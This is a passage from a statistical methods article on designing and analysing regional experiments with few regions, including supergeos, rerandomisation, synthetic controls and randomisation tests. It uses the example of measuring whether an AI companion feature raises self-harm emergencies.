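If a pair may contain any number of regions, the design with the lowest loss always puts all of them into a single pair. In the example, the best split is 980, 560, 430 and 240 against 910, 640, 390 and 250. The totals are 2,210 and 2,190, a gap of only 20, but a single coin toss now determines the assignment of all eight regions.

| Design | Standard deviation of the baseline gap | Possible allocations |
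|---|---|---|
| Any four of the eight regions | 792 | 70 |
| Four matched pairs | 114 | 16 |
| Two supergeo pairs | 32 | 4 |
| One best split | 20 | 2 |

Requiring closer balance between the groups leaves fewer allocations to choose from. Random assignment protects a study from differences between regions that the researchers failed to measure, because those differences tend to cancel out over many possible allocations. With only two allocations, regions 980 and 430 are in the same group whichever way the coin lands, so if both are about to lose a psychiatric hospital, random assignment cannot split those losses between the groups. Having fewer allocations also raises the smallest p-value that a significance test based on the random assignment can reach.

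Chen and colleagues make the point precise by imagining an adversary who sees the pairs before the coin tosses and then shifts each region's outcome by up to some percentage, in whichever pattern does the most damage. If we apply their formula to the eight regions and allow shifts of up to 5%, the standard deviation of the gap rises to 240 for the single best split, 233 for the matched pairs and 190 for the supergeos, so the most balanced design becomes the worst of the three. With shifts of up to 10%, the figures are 460, 354 and 357, so the matched pairs do about as well as the supergeos and allow four times as many allocations.

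Close balance may also be partly due to chance in last year's numbers. If emergencies happen independently, chance will give next year's gap a standard deviation of about √4,400, or 66, whichever split the company uses. Shrinking the baseline gap from 32 to 20 therefore brings almost no benefit, and it halves the number of allocations. Doing so overfits the design to quirks of the pre-period that will not recur.

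Chen and colleagues measured overfitting on 40 simulated regions by increasing the total number of regions in each pair from two to eight. The match in the pre-period kept improving as the pairs grew, but the match in the test period stopped improving once the pairs had four regions. The typical error in the estimated effect fell from 0.554 with two-region pairs to 0.100 with four-region pairs, and larger pairs did not reduce it further. Dividing 40 regions into four-region pairs gives ten pairs and 1,024 possible allocations, but dividing eight regions this way gives only two pairs and four possible allocations.

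Researchers can check for overfitting before the launch by building the groups on one part of the pre-period and testing whether they still match in another. Chen, Longfils and Remy build their pairs on the most recent data, because regions that matched recently are the most likely to stay alike, and test them on older data. For a real advertising experiment planned to last eight weeks, including two for delayed effects, they tested the design on the same eight weeks of the previous year. In simulations, testing the pairs on the data used to build them gave an error estimate that was much too low.

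### How well supergeos work on real data

Chen and colleagues compared supergeos with matched pairs using two sets of real sales and advertising records from the 210 American media markets. They built the groups on four weeks of data. In the following four weeks they added an artificial effect, an extra dollar of sales for every extra dollar of advertising, and checked how closely each design recovered it over 10,000 random allocations. In the first dataset, the typical error (the root mean square error) was 0.97 with matched pairs, about as large as the effect, and 0.42 with supergeos. In the second dataset, it fell from 2.03 to 0.30. They suspect the first dataset improved less because its sales were noisier, so groups that matched in the first four weeks no longer matched as well in the next four.

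These gains are large, and they come from real records with a simulated effect. But hundreds of markets give the program far more combinations to choose from than eight regions do, and it can match the big markets well while still using dozens of coin tosses to assign the treatment. Sales over four weeks also differ from self-harm over a year.

Shaw (2025), in *Adaptive Supergeo Design*, tries to make the supergeo method fast enough for thousands of regions. Shaw first uses principal component analysis to reduce each region's data to a few summary scores, and clusters regions with similar scores into candidate supergeos. (An earlier version used a neural network for this step.) An integer program then divides the candidates between treatment and control. In Shaw's benchmark, this approach took 0.2 seconds for 200 regions, compared with three minutes for an exact solver.

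The evidence that this helps is thin. All of it comes from simulated data, and several of the results sections describe what the simulations "are expected to" show. In one comparison, Shaw's method had an error of 0.024, against 0.066 for the original supergeo design. In another, its error was 7% higher than with randomising individual regions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Shaw concludes that the method is as precise as ordinary randomisation but no more precise, and that its advantage is convenience for advertisers who buy by large area.

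One of Shaw's failures is useful for small studies. A different clustering method grouped similar regions together, with all the rich ones in one supergeo and all the poor ones in another. The error more than quadrupled, because the program then had to balance about 20 extreme supergeos. A good supergeo combines regions that are unlike each other, as 980 and 560 are, so that their peculiarities average out.

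### Dropping regions that match badly

Researchers can also improve the match by leaving out regions that match poorly. Chen, Longfils and Remy do this by adding imaginary regions that perfectly match any real region but can't be paired with each other. The algorithm pairs them with the real regions that are hardest to match, and the researchers discard those pairs. In a simulation with 100 regions, going from 50 pairs to 45 cut the error almost in half.

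A related method, trimmed match, drops pairs after the experiment instead. For each candidate value of the effect, it subtracts that value from each pair's difference, ranks the pairs by the result, and discards the same number from the top and the bottom. The estimate is the value at which the remaining adjusted differences average zero. The method uses the data to choose how many pairs to discard, up to half of them.

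Dropping pairs is harmless if the treatment has the same effect everywhere. If it doesn't, the study measures the effect only in the regions that were easy to match. Suppose the researchers drop the two worst-matched pairs in the example, which are the four largest regions. The baseline gap then has a standard deviation of just 41. Suppose also that the companion feature raises self-harm by 3% in those four regions, where more people use it, and by 0.5% in the other four. Across all eight regions the rise is about 2.3%, but the study will find a rise of around 0.5%, however many years it runs.

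Chen and colleagues tested this on the 210 markets by making the artificial effect larger in markets with more sales, starting from about 1 in the smallest. With matched pairs and trimmed match, the average estimate was off by 0.43 in the first dataset and 0.51 in the second. With supergeos and no trimming, it was off by less than 0.01. Supergeos also had a smaller typical error, at 0.38 against 0.58 in the first dataset and 0.47 against 0.65 in the second. When the effect varied at random instead, trimming caused hardly any bias. When the effect was the same everywhere, trimmed pairs did about as well as supergeos.

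Whether the effects of advertising vary with a region's size is an open question. The harms of AI very likely do, since people in big cities probably take up new software sooner. Dropping a region from a harm study also doesn't protect its residents, who may still get the feature later based on results from other regions.

### Drawing again until the groups balance

Clinical statisticians avoid lopsided groups in a different way, called rerandomisation. They draw an allocation at random, check how well the groups match, and draw again if the match is poor. *Rerandomization under Interference* (2026) traces the idea to the statistician Ronald Fisher in 1926. Morgan and Rubin worked out the theory in *Rerandomization to improve covariate balance in experiments* (2012). *Asymptotic Theory of Rerandomization in Treatment-Control Experiments* (2016) sets out the steps. Researchers collect data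 on the units, decide what counts as acceptable balance, and draw until an allocation passes. After the experiment, they analyse the results in a way that accounts for the discarded draws. They have to fix the standard for balance before the first draw, because otherwise they could keep drawing until they got an allocation they liked for some other reason.

Constrained randomisation involves listing all the possible allocations, deleting the unbalanced ones and picking one of the rest at random. Eight regions give 70 possible allocations. If the researchers accept any baseline gap of up to 200 emergencies, 18 allocations remain, and the standard deviation of the gap among them is 123. Matched pairs would have allowed 16 of the 18. The other two put regions 980, 640, 250 and 240 in one group and the remaining four in the other. So with these regions and this cutoff, the clinical method and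 the marketing method produce almost the same design.

A stricter cutoff can force some regions to share a group. If the largest acceptable gap is 60, eight allocations remain and the standard deviation falls to 42. But in all eight, regions 980 and 560 are in one group and regions 910 and 640 are in the other. Without a cutoff, any two regions share a group in only 30 of the 70 allocations. The cutoff has unintentionally created a pair of supergeos. If one company runs the hospitals in regions 980 and 560 and changes how they record self-harm, both affected regions will be in the same group in all eight allocations. An analyst who counts them as two independent regions will overestimate the strength of the evidence.

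Ivers and colleagues give a smaller example with four clusters, whose baseline scores are 25, 50, 60 and 75. Only two of the six possible allocations keep the groups' average scores within 10 points of each other, and both put the best and worst clusters together. They warn that such an allocation is no longer truly random and that readers may suspect the investigators of arranging it. Before the draw, researchers should therefore count how often each pair of regions shares a group among the allocations that meet the cutoff, and loosen the cutoff if any pair always does. They should also check for pairs that never share a group, though matching separates paired regions on purpose.

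In a large experiment, a stricter balance cutoff mostly means drawing more allocations before one passes, which is the drawback *Rerandomization under Interference* describes. In a small experiment, it can leave too few allocations to choose from. Kristunas, Grayling and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mind the gap* that keeping the best-balanced 10% of allocations leaves 1,287 for a trial with 16 clusters but only seven for a trial with eight, and readers might not accept a choice among seven as random.

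In simulations by Kristunas and colleagues, rerandomisation improved the chance of detecting a real effect even though every analysis adjusted for the same regional characteristics. In trials with 26 clusters, choosing from the best-balanced 10% of allocations raised that chance by 6.4 percentage points over the average for simple randomisation, and by 17.8 points over the worst-balanced 10%. They argue that the second comparison matters more than people have assumed, because simple randomisation can produce one of the bad allocations. Some statisticians still doubt that rerandomisation is worthwhile, since an analyst can adjust for imbalances afterwards. *Does Rerandomization Help Beyond Covariate Adjustment?* (2025) notes that several papers have only conjectured that it still improves precision after such adjustment in small samples.

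This argument seems right for a regional rollout, which a company will probably run only once. The size of the gain is less certain, because the simulated trials had at least ten clusters and every cluster had 300 people. In the example, the largest region has four times as many emergencies as the smallest.

### What to balance

So far the groups have had to match on one number, last year's emergencies. To balance several characteristics, or covariates, at once, Kristunas and colleagues use the score

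B = Σ w × (average in treated regions − average in control regions)²,

which adds up one term for each covariate. The weight w is 1 divided by the covariate's variance between regions, so that income in dollars does not swamp an unemployment rate in per cent. Researchers then keep the allocations with the lowest B.

With eight regions, researchers can balance the groups on only a few characteristics. If half of the 70 possible allocations pass each of three unrelated checks, about nine will pass all three. If a quarter pass each check, about one will. Sorting regions into categories is no easier. Kristunas and colleagues describe a planned trial in ten emergency departments, which differed in size, in whether they had a mental-health team, and in whether patients could get an urgent follow-up appointment. Dividing the departments in two on each characteristic made eight categories, and only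 two contained more than one department.

Each covariate also has a drawback at the analysis stage. Kristunas and colleagues found that the false positive rate differed from the intended 5% unless analysts adjusted for every covariate they had balanced. But eight regions provide only eight data points. Estimating the overall level and the effect of the feature uses two of them, and each covariate uses another. In simulations with 18 clusters, adjusting for strong predictors of the outcome made a real effect easier to detect, while adjusting for many weak ones made it harder. Across the study, adjusting for weak covariates reduced power by up to 20 percentage points.

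A regional study of an AI feature can therefore balance perhaps two or three covariates, and the researchers should have a reason to expect each to predict harm. *Enhancing LPG adoption in Ghana (ELAG)*, a trial of cleaner cooking fuel, is a good model. Its researchers gave a reason for including each covariate, such as the distance to the nearest refuelling station, and set the largest acceptable imbalance in advance. An outside epidemiologist ran the draw, and the field staff did not learn the result until they had finished the baseline survey.

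The level of harm is an obvious variable to balance, but its trend may matter more. Suppose emergencies have been growing by 4% a year in the regions that had 980 and 560 last year, and have been flat in those that had 910 and 640. The two supergeos match almost perfectly on last year's totals. But if the growth continues, the first will record about 62 more emergencies next year even without any new feature. That is more than the 44 that a 2% effect would add across all the treated regions.

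A program described in mlsynth's *Parallel-Trends Supergeo Design (PANGEO)*, part of a free software library, builds supergeos from trends. For each possible pair it calculates the gap g between the two sides in every week or month of the pre-period, and scores the pair by

Σₜ (gₜ − ḡ)²,

where ḡ is the average gap. Two supergeos can differ in level and still score a perfect zero, as long as the difference stays constant. This suits difference-in-differences, which removes constant differences anyway. In a simulation by the program's developers, it recovered the effect about 30 times more precisely than matching on totals, but they had given the regions the same average and different seasonal patterns, a case made for the method. They also say that matching on totals is adequate, and simpler, for an outcome with no trend or seasons. Self-harm has both in many places, so researchers would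 do well to check the trends even if they match on totals.

The program can include other covariates by adding a penalty for each imbalance. For an AI study, the most important is probably how much people used AI before the launch. More people will try a new feature where more already have the assistant, so an imbalance in earlier use makes the adoption gap unrepresentative. Suppose 40% of people in the treated regions and 20% in the control regions already use the assistant, and half of existing users take up the companion feature wherever it is available. Then 20% of people in the treated regions will use the feature, but only 15% will if the company later launches it in all the regions, where an average of 30% already use the assistant. If harm is proportional to use, the experiment would overstate the effect of a full rollout by a third.

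Mental health may also have already been changing differently in regions with heavy AI use, if earlier versions of the assistant were affecting it. Researchers therefore need to survey AI use, including use of rival products, before randomising regions, because they will use the results to help decide which allocations are acceptable.

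## Choosing and weighting regions with synthetic controls

The designs so far add all of each region's emergencies to either the treated total or the control total. With few regions, there may be no way to split them into two groups that match closely. Synthetic control gives researchers more freedom by letting them weight some regions more heavily than others. Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced the method in 2003 in a study of the economic costs of conflict in the Basque Country. *Synthetic Control Misconceptions* (Pickett, Hill and Cowan, 2026) counts more than 5,000 uses of it since then.

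### A weighted average as the comparison

Suppose a company switches on the companion feature in one region and keeps it off in two others, A and B. The table gives invented rates of self-harm emergencies per 100,000 people.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Study year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated region | 170 | 173 | 176 | 183 |
| Control region A | 200 | 212 | 224 | 236 |
| Control region B | 160 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
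| ¼ of A plus ¾ of B | 170 | 173 | 176 | 179 |

A mixture of one quarter A and three quarters B matches the treated region in all three earlier years. Neither control region is a good comparison on its own, since the rate in A climbs four times as fast as in the treated region and the rate in B does not climb. In the study year the rate is 179 in the mixture and 183 in the treated region, so the estimated effect is 4. Difference-in-differences with a plain average of A and B would give an estimate of only 1, because that average rose by 6 in the study year and the treated region rose by 7.

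In general, researchers look for weights wⱼ that bring the weighted average of the control regions' outcomes, Σ wⱼYⱼₜ, close to the treated region's outcome in every period t before the launch. They then use the same weights after the launch to estimate the counterfactual, the outcome the treated region would have had without the feature. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, which prevents extrapolation (*Synthetic Control*, 2026). If the treated region had started at 250, no such average of A and B could have matched it.

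Real regions rarely match this well. Two control regions leave only one weight to choose freely, which is normally enough to match one number exactly. Four control regions leave three weights to choose freely.

A close match can also occur by chance. Pickett and colleagues imagine a treated unit whose outcome averages 1 and control units whose outcomes average 0, all with random noise. If researchers have one earlier observation and plenty of controls, they can match the treated unit perfectly, but only by picking controls that happened to be high at the time. Those controls then fall back to 0, and the researchers find an effect of 1 that does not exist. For self-harm, several years of monthly counts are therefore much safer than three annual rates. Pickett and colleagues also ran simulations based on American employment data, and advise against using the closeness of the match to choose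 between versions of the method.

### Choosing both groups at once

In most studies somebody else has already decided which region gets the treatment. Abadie and Zhao (2026), in *Synthetic Controls for Experimental Design*, use the weights to make that decision too. Their method has one set of weights, w, for the treated regions and another, v, for the control regions. It chooses both to

minimise ‖X̄ − Σ wⱼXⱼ‖² + ‖X̄ − Σ vⱼXⱼ‖²

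subject to

- Σ wⱼ = 1 and Σ vⱼ = 1
- wⱼ ≥ 0 and vⱼ ≥ 0
- wⱼvⱼ = 0 for every region
- m ≤ number of regions with wⱼ > 0 ≤ M.

Xⱼ lists what researchers know about region j before the launch, such as its emergency rate in each past month, its share of young people and its earlier use of AI. X̄ is the average of these lists over all the regions, Σ fⱼXⱼ, where fⱼ can be the region's share of the national population. The first term adds up the squared differences between the weighted average of the treated regions and X̄ over every item. The second term does the same for the control regions. Researchers usually put the items on a common scale first.

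The condition wⱼvⱼ = 0 keeps any region from being in both groups, and m and M limit how many regions get the feature. Suppose the national rate is 200. The company could treat regions with rates of 190 and 230, weighted ¾ and ¼, and compare them with regions at 160 and 240, weighted equally. Both averages are exactly 200. A region with zero weight in both groups goes without the feature and plays no part in the estimate, which is

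Σ wⱼYⱼₜ − Σ vⱼYⱼₜ.

The objective doesn't account for how noisy each region is. Chance alone moves the count in a region with 240 emergencies a year by about 6.5%. If that region had a weight of ¾, the noise would move the treated average by almost 5%, more than twice the 2% effect in the running example. A company with regions of very different sizes should probably cap the weight on small ones.

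### The average effect and the effect on treated regions

Matching both groups to the national average is a way to estimate the average effect across the country, Σ fⱼ[Yⱼ(1) − Yⱼ(0)]. The effect on the treated regions, Σ wⱼ[Yⱼ(1) − Yⱼ(0)], counts only the places that got the feature. Suppose again that the feature raises self-harm by 3% in the four largest regions and by 0.5% in the other four. A study that treats only regions 980 and 640 will find about 3% if its controls are good. That is correct for those two regions, but the national figure is 2.3%. A regulator deciding whether to switch the feature off where it is already running needs the 3%, and a company deciding whether to launch nationwide needs the 2.3%.

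Abadie and Zhao offer a second version for researchers who care more about the treated regions. It replaces the second term of the objective with β‖Σ wⱼXⱼ − Σ vⱼXⱼ‖², which compares the treated and control groups. A large β favours groups that resemble each other even if neither resembles the country. They suggest β = 1 as a default. A third version builds a separate synthetic control for each treated region. It tends to select fewer regions for treatment, but in their simulations it was less accurate than the second version with a large β.

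A national average can also hide large differences between regions. A region of students and a region of pensioners, each given half the weight, can have the same average age as a region of people in their forties, but they may not have the same rate of self-harm. Abadie and Zhao recommend grouping similar regions into clusters and running the design within each cluster, though eight regions would allow two clusters at most.

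### How much better it does than randomising

Abadie and Zhao tested the design on weekly sales at 45 Walmart stores from February 2010 to October 2012. They chose the weights using the first 100 weeks, kept the next 28 for a significance test, and pretended an experiment began in July 2012 and ran for 15 weeks. Nothing changed in the stores, so any effect they found was an error. With at most two treated stores, the typical weekly error was 0.018 of average sales, compared with 0.312 when they instead picked two stores at random and compared average sales.

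Most of that gap comes from how they analysed the random draws. They subtracted average sales in the untreated stores from average sales in the treated ones, without adjusting for each store's earlier sales. Stores differ greatly in size, so a large error was inevitable. When they compared stores only with those that had the most similar past sales, the error after randomisation fell to between 0.063 and 0.070. The synthetic control design was still three and a half to four times as accurate. The five methods compared did not include difference-in-differences, which would have removed constant differences between stores.

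The error of 0.018 also comes from one design in one 15-week period, while the figures for randomisation are averages over 1,000 draws. The synthetic control error rose to 0.027 with up to four treated stores and fell to 0.012 with up to five, so some of these differences are probably due to chance. Even an error of 1.8% is about as large as a 2% rise in self-harm, although weekly errors would partly cancel out over a year.

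Their simulation is closer in size to a regional rollout. It has 15 units, seven measured characteristics, 11 unmeasured ones and 25 periods before the treatment. The true effects average about 8 in size. Over 1,000 simulated datasets, these were the typical errors:

| Method | Two treated units | Up to seven treated units |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic control design | 2.00 | 0.97 |
| Plain randomisation | 4.70 | 3.01 |
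| Randomisation within similar groups | 3.53 | 1.85 |
| Randomisation, then regression on the characteristics | 6.00 | 3.90 |

When a company can treat about half its regions, randomising within groups of similar regions has roughly twice the error of the synthetic control design. Regression adjustment produced larger errors than no adjustment, because 15 units are too few to estimate the influence of seven characteristics.

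### What the comparison assumes

The simulated data came from the same kind of model that the method relies on, known as a linear factor model. (Abadie and Zhao report similar results from a nonlinear version.) Without the feature, the outcome in region j at time t is

Yⱼₜ = δₜ + θₜZⱼ + λₜμⱼ + εⱼₜ.

Here δₜ is a change that affects the whole country equally. Zⱼ is a characteristic researchers can measure, such as the share of people under 25, and μⱼ is one they can't, such as how readily local doctors send patients to hospital. θₜ and λₜ are the effects of Zⱼ and μⱼ at time t. These effects may change from month to month but are the same in every region. The last term is local noise.

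If the weighted averages of Z and μ are the same in both groups, everything but the noise cancels when researchers subtract one group's outcomes from the other's. Researchers can't match μ directly, so they match a long record of outcomes. If the groups' outcomes moved together for years while λ kept changing, their averages of μ are probably similar. Abadie and Zhao prove an upper bound on the remaining bias, assuming a perfect match. This bound grows with the number of unmeasured characteristics and with the noise, and it halves when the number of matched periods quadruples.

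This reasoning requires each region's characteristics to stay fixed. If a psychiatric hospital closes during the study, μ changes in that region and the old weights no longer balance the groups. The reasoning also fails if a characteristic begins to matter only after the launch. Suppose a dangerous new drug arrives by sea and spreads along the coast. Being coastal had no influence on self-harm before, so weights based on even a perfect record of past emergencies could not have balanced the groups on it.

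The model has a similar equation for outcomes with the feature, in which the effect can also depend on Z and μ. So for the treated regions to represent the country, researchers must match on both past harm and whatever makes people more or less susceptible to the feature. Earlier use of AI is probably one such factor. Synthetic controls also normally require that there are no spillovers and that nobody responds before the launch (*Targeted Synthetic Control Method*, 2026).

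### Whether to give up randomisation

Abadie and Zhao's design does not assign treatment at random. They accept that random assignment is unbiased on average over all possible draws, but write that this "is of little comfort to a researcher" who gets only one draw.

Kasy (2016), in *Why Experimenters Might Not Always Want to Randomize*, generalises the argument. The expected error of a random design is the average of the errors of the allocations it might pick, so it can't be lower than the error of the best one. Kasy's example has four units with baseline scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each unit's outcome is its score, plus 1 if treated, plus noise. Treating two units chosen at random gives a mean squared error of 2.7. Randomising within the pairs 0–1 and 2–3 reduces it to 1.5, and always treating either the middle two or the outer two reduces it to 1.0. The designs rank in the same order when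 outcomes instead fall with the square of the score.

Defenders of randomisation reply that researchers can balance only what they have measured. Kasy answers that leaving measured differences in place can only make the unmeasured ones worse, and that an allocation based only on measured characteristics is still valid among units with the same characteristics. But the proof assumes that the units are drawn independently and at random from a larger population. Eight provinces that make up a whole country are not drawn this way, and no two of them have the same characteristics.

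In *A Theory of Experimenters*, Banerjee, Chassang and colleagues (2020) defend randomisation as a way of convincing sceptics. In their model, an experimenter gives weight λ to their own expectations and 1 − λ to the least favourable view in the audience. With N participants, decisions based on a standard randomised trial fall short of the best possible by at most √(1/N). Decisions based on any fixed allocation fall short by more than (1 − λ)ξ, where ξ measures how much a sceptic thinks the experiment could have missed by not treating different people. Randomising is therefore better when √(1/N) is smaller than (1 − λ)ξ.

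In Banerjee and colleagues' example, ξ is 1/8. If the experimenter gives equal weight to both views, the theorem's guarantee that randomising is better applies only with more than 256 participants. Even if nearly all the weight goes to the sceptics, the guarantee requires more than 64. If regions are the participants, eight regions are far too few for it to apply. Banerjee and colleagues also find that fixed designs are usually best when the sample is small and the experimenter cares little about the audience.

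The two sides also differ on when the critic objects. In Kasy's worst-case analysis, the critic sees the allocation first and then imagines the most damaging flaw, so randomisation provides no protection. Banerjee and colleagues have the critic object before the draw, when nobody knows which allocation to attack. They say randomisation helps people agree on a procedure in advance, but concede that someone may well find fault with the allocation afterwards.

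### When the company has an interest in the result

A company that runs its own harm study would presumably prefer to find no harm. Suppose it knows that the region with 980 emergencies a year is about to open a crisis centre that will cut them by 5%, or 49 a year. If the company put that region in the treated group, the cut would hide a 2% rise across the group, which is about 44 emergencies a year.

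An algorithm doesn't prevent this, because somebody has to choose its settings. The company could try different characteristics, pre-periods and limits on the number of treated regions until it found a well-balanced design that treated region 980. The analysis involves further choices. Pickett and colleagues show that in the standard method, estimates depend on which category researchers leave out when they describe a population by race, education or industry. Their example has 60 possible combinations of omitted categories. Two popular statistics packages also weight characteristics differently by default.

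Kasy suggests a remedy in a footnote, crediting the economist Michael Kremer. After the algorithm has formed the groups, a coin toss decides which one gets the treatment. This suits Abadie and Zhao's basic design, provided the control group also meets the size limits, because swapping the two groups does not change the value of the objective. The company would then have only an even chance of treating region 980. But if it knew of a second region with falling emergencies, it could put both in the same group, so that one toss would decide whether both were treated.

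Banerjee and colleagues leave self-interested experimenters out of their model. They argue that randomisation has value even when everyone is honest, and that a regulator with a single set of beliefs would do better to choose the best-balanced allocation. A regulator could do that here by running the algorithm itself on public data. But parents, legislators and rival companies will not all share the regulator's beliefs, and under Banerjee and colleagues' model, a lottery is better when beliefs differ.

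A company deciding privately whether to keep a feature can reasonably use Abadie and Zhao's design as it stands. If it wants others to believe a safety claim, it should accept some loss of precision and let an outsider draw the allocation from a published list of well-balanced ones, such as the 16 that matched pairs allow. Kasy endorses this kind of compromise. Researchers can still analyse the result with synthetic control weights, as long as they publish the code before the draw.

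### Estimating the effect once the groups are fixed

Marketing researchers have several other ways to estimate the counterfactual, and a local shock during the study affects each one differently. Suppose the company has treated regions 980, 560, 430 and 240, and a hospital group in region 980 starts recording self-harm more thoroughly. This raises the region's recorded emergencies by 5%, or 49.

Vaver and Koehler's original method, regression on regions, estimates the counterfactual for a treated region as β₀ + β₁y₀, where y₀ is that region's earlier outcome. If the four treated regions counted equally, the change in recording would raise the estimated effect by a quarter of 5%, or about 1.25 percentage points. But region 980 would stand out from the other three, and the extra scatter would widen the margin of error. The drawback of the regression is that eight regions provide only eight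 observations for estimating three coefficients.

Time-based regression, which Kerman, Wang and Vaver developed for studies with few regions, adds up the regions in each group and uses one observation per week or month. It fits

yₜ = α + βxₜ + error

to the pre-period, where y is the treated total and x the control total. During the study, it predicts the treated total from the control total and counts the difference as the effect. If α is 20 and β is 0.9, a month with 200 emergencies in the control regions implies 200 in the treated regions, and an actual count of 204 implies 4 extra. Researchers add up these differences over the study. The method works even with one treated and one control region. In the version that Google now offers advertisers, described in Google's *Time-based regression*, the regression uses group averages and β cannot be negative.

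Adding up the regions hides the change in recording. All 49 extra emergencies go into the treated total, where they look like a 2.2% rise caused by the feature, and analysts can no longer spot the problem by comparing regions. If the change came several months after the launch, a graph of the monthly differences would still show a jump. A shock that affects both groups doesn't bias the estimate as long as it moves them in the same proportion as past fluctuations did.

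Steady growth can bias time-based regression even without a shock, because random noise in the control series tends to flatten the estimated slope. Suppose self-harm emergencies in the two groups move one for one around an average of 200, but noise reduces the estimate of β to 0.8. If self-harm then rises nationally and both groups reach 220, the model predicts only 216 for the treated regions, a false excess of 4 emergencies, or almost 2%. Kerman and colleagues found the method almost unbiased in thousands of simulated experiments with a stable relationship. When they made sales grow by 0.5% a week, a variant that allows for noise in the control series did better. The retailer Wayfair uses time-based regression and sets aside a validation period between assigning regions and starting the test, to check that the groups stay stable.

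With a synthetic control, a shock in one comparison region biases the estimated effect in proportion to that region's weight. In the three-region example, a change in recording that added 4 to the rate in region B would raise the synthetic control by 3 and cut the estimated effect from 4 to 1. The same change in region A would cut the estimated effect only to 3.

Meta's free software for regional experiments, GeoLift, uses augmented synthetic control, which corrects for an imperfect match. The counterfactual is

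Σ wⱼYⱼ + [m(X₁) − Σ wⱼm(Xⱼ)],

where X₁ is the treated region's record before the launch, and m is a prediction of the outcome during the study from such a record. Researchers fit m to the control regions using ridge regression, which keeps the coefficients small to avoid overfitting. Suppose the treated region's earlier rate was 206, but the best mixture of control regions reached only 200. In the study year the mixture is at 204 and the treated region at 211, an apparent effect of 7. If each extra case in the past predicts half an extra case in the study year, the correction adds 0.5 × 6 = 3 to the counterfactual, and the effect falls to 4.

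The correction allows some extrapolation, which ordinary synthetic control forbids, and a shock to a control region can distort the correction. If the control region with the highest past rate starts recording more cases, past rates will seem to predict the study year more strongly. If the 0.5 became 1.5, the correction would be 9 and the estimated effect −2, so the feature would appear to prevent self-harm, even before counting the rise in the mixture itself. According to mlsynth, GeoLift also removes constant differences between regions by default, so in practice the correction applies to differences in how regions' rates change over time.

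GeoLift can also help choose the treated regions by looking for markets where a real effect would be easiest to detect (mlsynth, *GeoLift Market Selection (GEOLIFT)*). Abadie and Zhao point out that such designs measure the effect in the regions that are easiest to track, which may not represent the country. Meta recommends at least 25 periods before the treatment and more than 20 regions (*facebookincubator/GeoLift*, 2024). Monthly hospital records can supply enough periods, but a company with eight regions has less than half the recommended number.

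None of these estimators can separate the feature's effect from a shock that hits only the treated regions at launch. Researchers have to look for such shocks in other records. They could ask hospitals in all eight regions to report closures and changes in recording, and they could run the same analysis on emergency visits for broken wrists. If those visits also rise in the treated regions, the companion feature is probably not the cause.

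## Standard errors and significance tests with few regions

Suppose each of the eight regions has two million people and records about 4,000 self-harm emergencies a year. In the year after the companion feature launches, emergencies grow by 3.5 percentage points more in the four treated regions than in the four control regions. An analyst who treats the 16 million residents as independent observations will calculate that chance alone would produce a gap this large in about 3% of studies, and will report a statistically significant harm.

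That calculation is wrong because people in the same region share hospitals, employers and local news. If a hospital group changes how it records self-harm, hundreds of records change together. When records within a region are modestly correlated in this way, the true figure is about 19%.

### Why more people don't help much

Apart from the national trend and any effect of the feature, the percentage change in a region's emergencies can be written as u + e. The term u is a local change that affects the whole region, such as the new recording practice, and its variance, τ², is the between-region variation. The term e is chance variation in individual cases. A count of c emergencies has a relative variance of about 1/c, and a year-to-year change involves two counts, so the variance of e is about 2/c.

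The average change over k treated regions therefore has a variance of (τ² + 2/c)/k, and so does the average over k control regions. If regions move independently, the variance of the difference is the sum:

2τ²/k + 4/(kc).

Since kc is the yearly number of emergencies in each group, 4/(kc) shrinks as the study covers more people, however they are spread over regions. But 2τ²/k shrinks only with more regions.

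Suppose local changes typically move a region's emergencies by 3% a year. With four regions in each group, the variance of the estimated effect is 0.00045 from local changes plus 0.00025 from chance variation among individuals, so the standard error is 2.6%. An analyst who ignored regions would count only the 0.00025, report a standard error of 1.6%, and raise a false alarm in 24% of studies of a harmless feature. If every region had ten times as many people, the true standard error would fall only to 2.2%, while the analyst's would fall to 0.5% and false alarms would rise to 65%. Doubling the number of regions instead would reduce the true standard error to 1.9%.

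MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, give the general rule that ignoring the clusters understates the variance by a factor of 1 + (M − 1)ρ, where M is the number of people in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between two people in the same cluster. In the example, ρ is less than one millionth, but M is two million, so the factor is 2.8.

Economists have demonstrated the problem by assigning invented laws to American states at random and testing whether the laws affected earnings in a national survey. According to MacKinnon and colleagues, analyses that ignored the clustering of workers by state found effects far more often than the intended 5% of the time.

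### The randomisation test

A randomisation test doesn't require an estimate of τ, because the only randomness it relies on is the company's coin tosses. Suppose that, in the four matched pairs from the earlier example (980–910, 640–560, 430–390 and 250–240), emergencies grew faster in the treated region than in its partner by 5, 3 and 2 percentage points in the first three pairs, and slower by 1 point in the last. The test has four steps.

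1. Average the four differences, which gives 2.25.
2. Assume that the feature changed nothing in any region. Each region would then have had the same growth whichever way the coins landed.
3. Work out the average for every other allocation. If the last coin had landed the other way, for instance, the −1 would have been +1 and the average 2.75. Four coins give 16 allocations.
4. Count the averages at least as far from zero as the real one. There are four (2.75, 2.25, −2.25 and −2.75), so the p-value is 4/16, or 0.25.

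If the last difference had also been positive, the real average would have been the largest possible. The p-value would still have been 2/16, or 0.125, because swapping every treated region with its partner produces an equally large average with the opposite sign. Four matched pairs therefore cannot produce a significant result at the 5% level in this test, even if self-harm doubles in all the treated regions.

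| Design | Possible allocations | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Any four of eight regions | 70 | 0.029 |
| Four matched pairs | 16 | 0.125 |
| Two supergeo pairs | 4 | 0.5 |
| One best split of eight regions | 2 | 1 |
| Six matched pairs (twelve regions) | 64 | 0.031 |

Researchers who commit in advance to testing only for harm can halve most of these p-values, but four pairs still reach only 0.0625. If any four of the eight regions can be assigned to treatment, a two-sided test can find harm at the 5% level, but only if emergencies grew more in every treated region than in every control region, because the next p-value up is 4/70, or 0.057.

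The same procedure gives a confidence interval. Researchers subtract an assumed effect from each treated region's growth, rerun the test, and keep every effect the test doesn't reject. With four pairs, a 95% interval would include every number. An 87.5% interval runs from the smallest pair difference to the largest, here from −1 to 5 percentage points. Publishing that interval seems more honest than writing that the study "found no significant harm".

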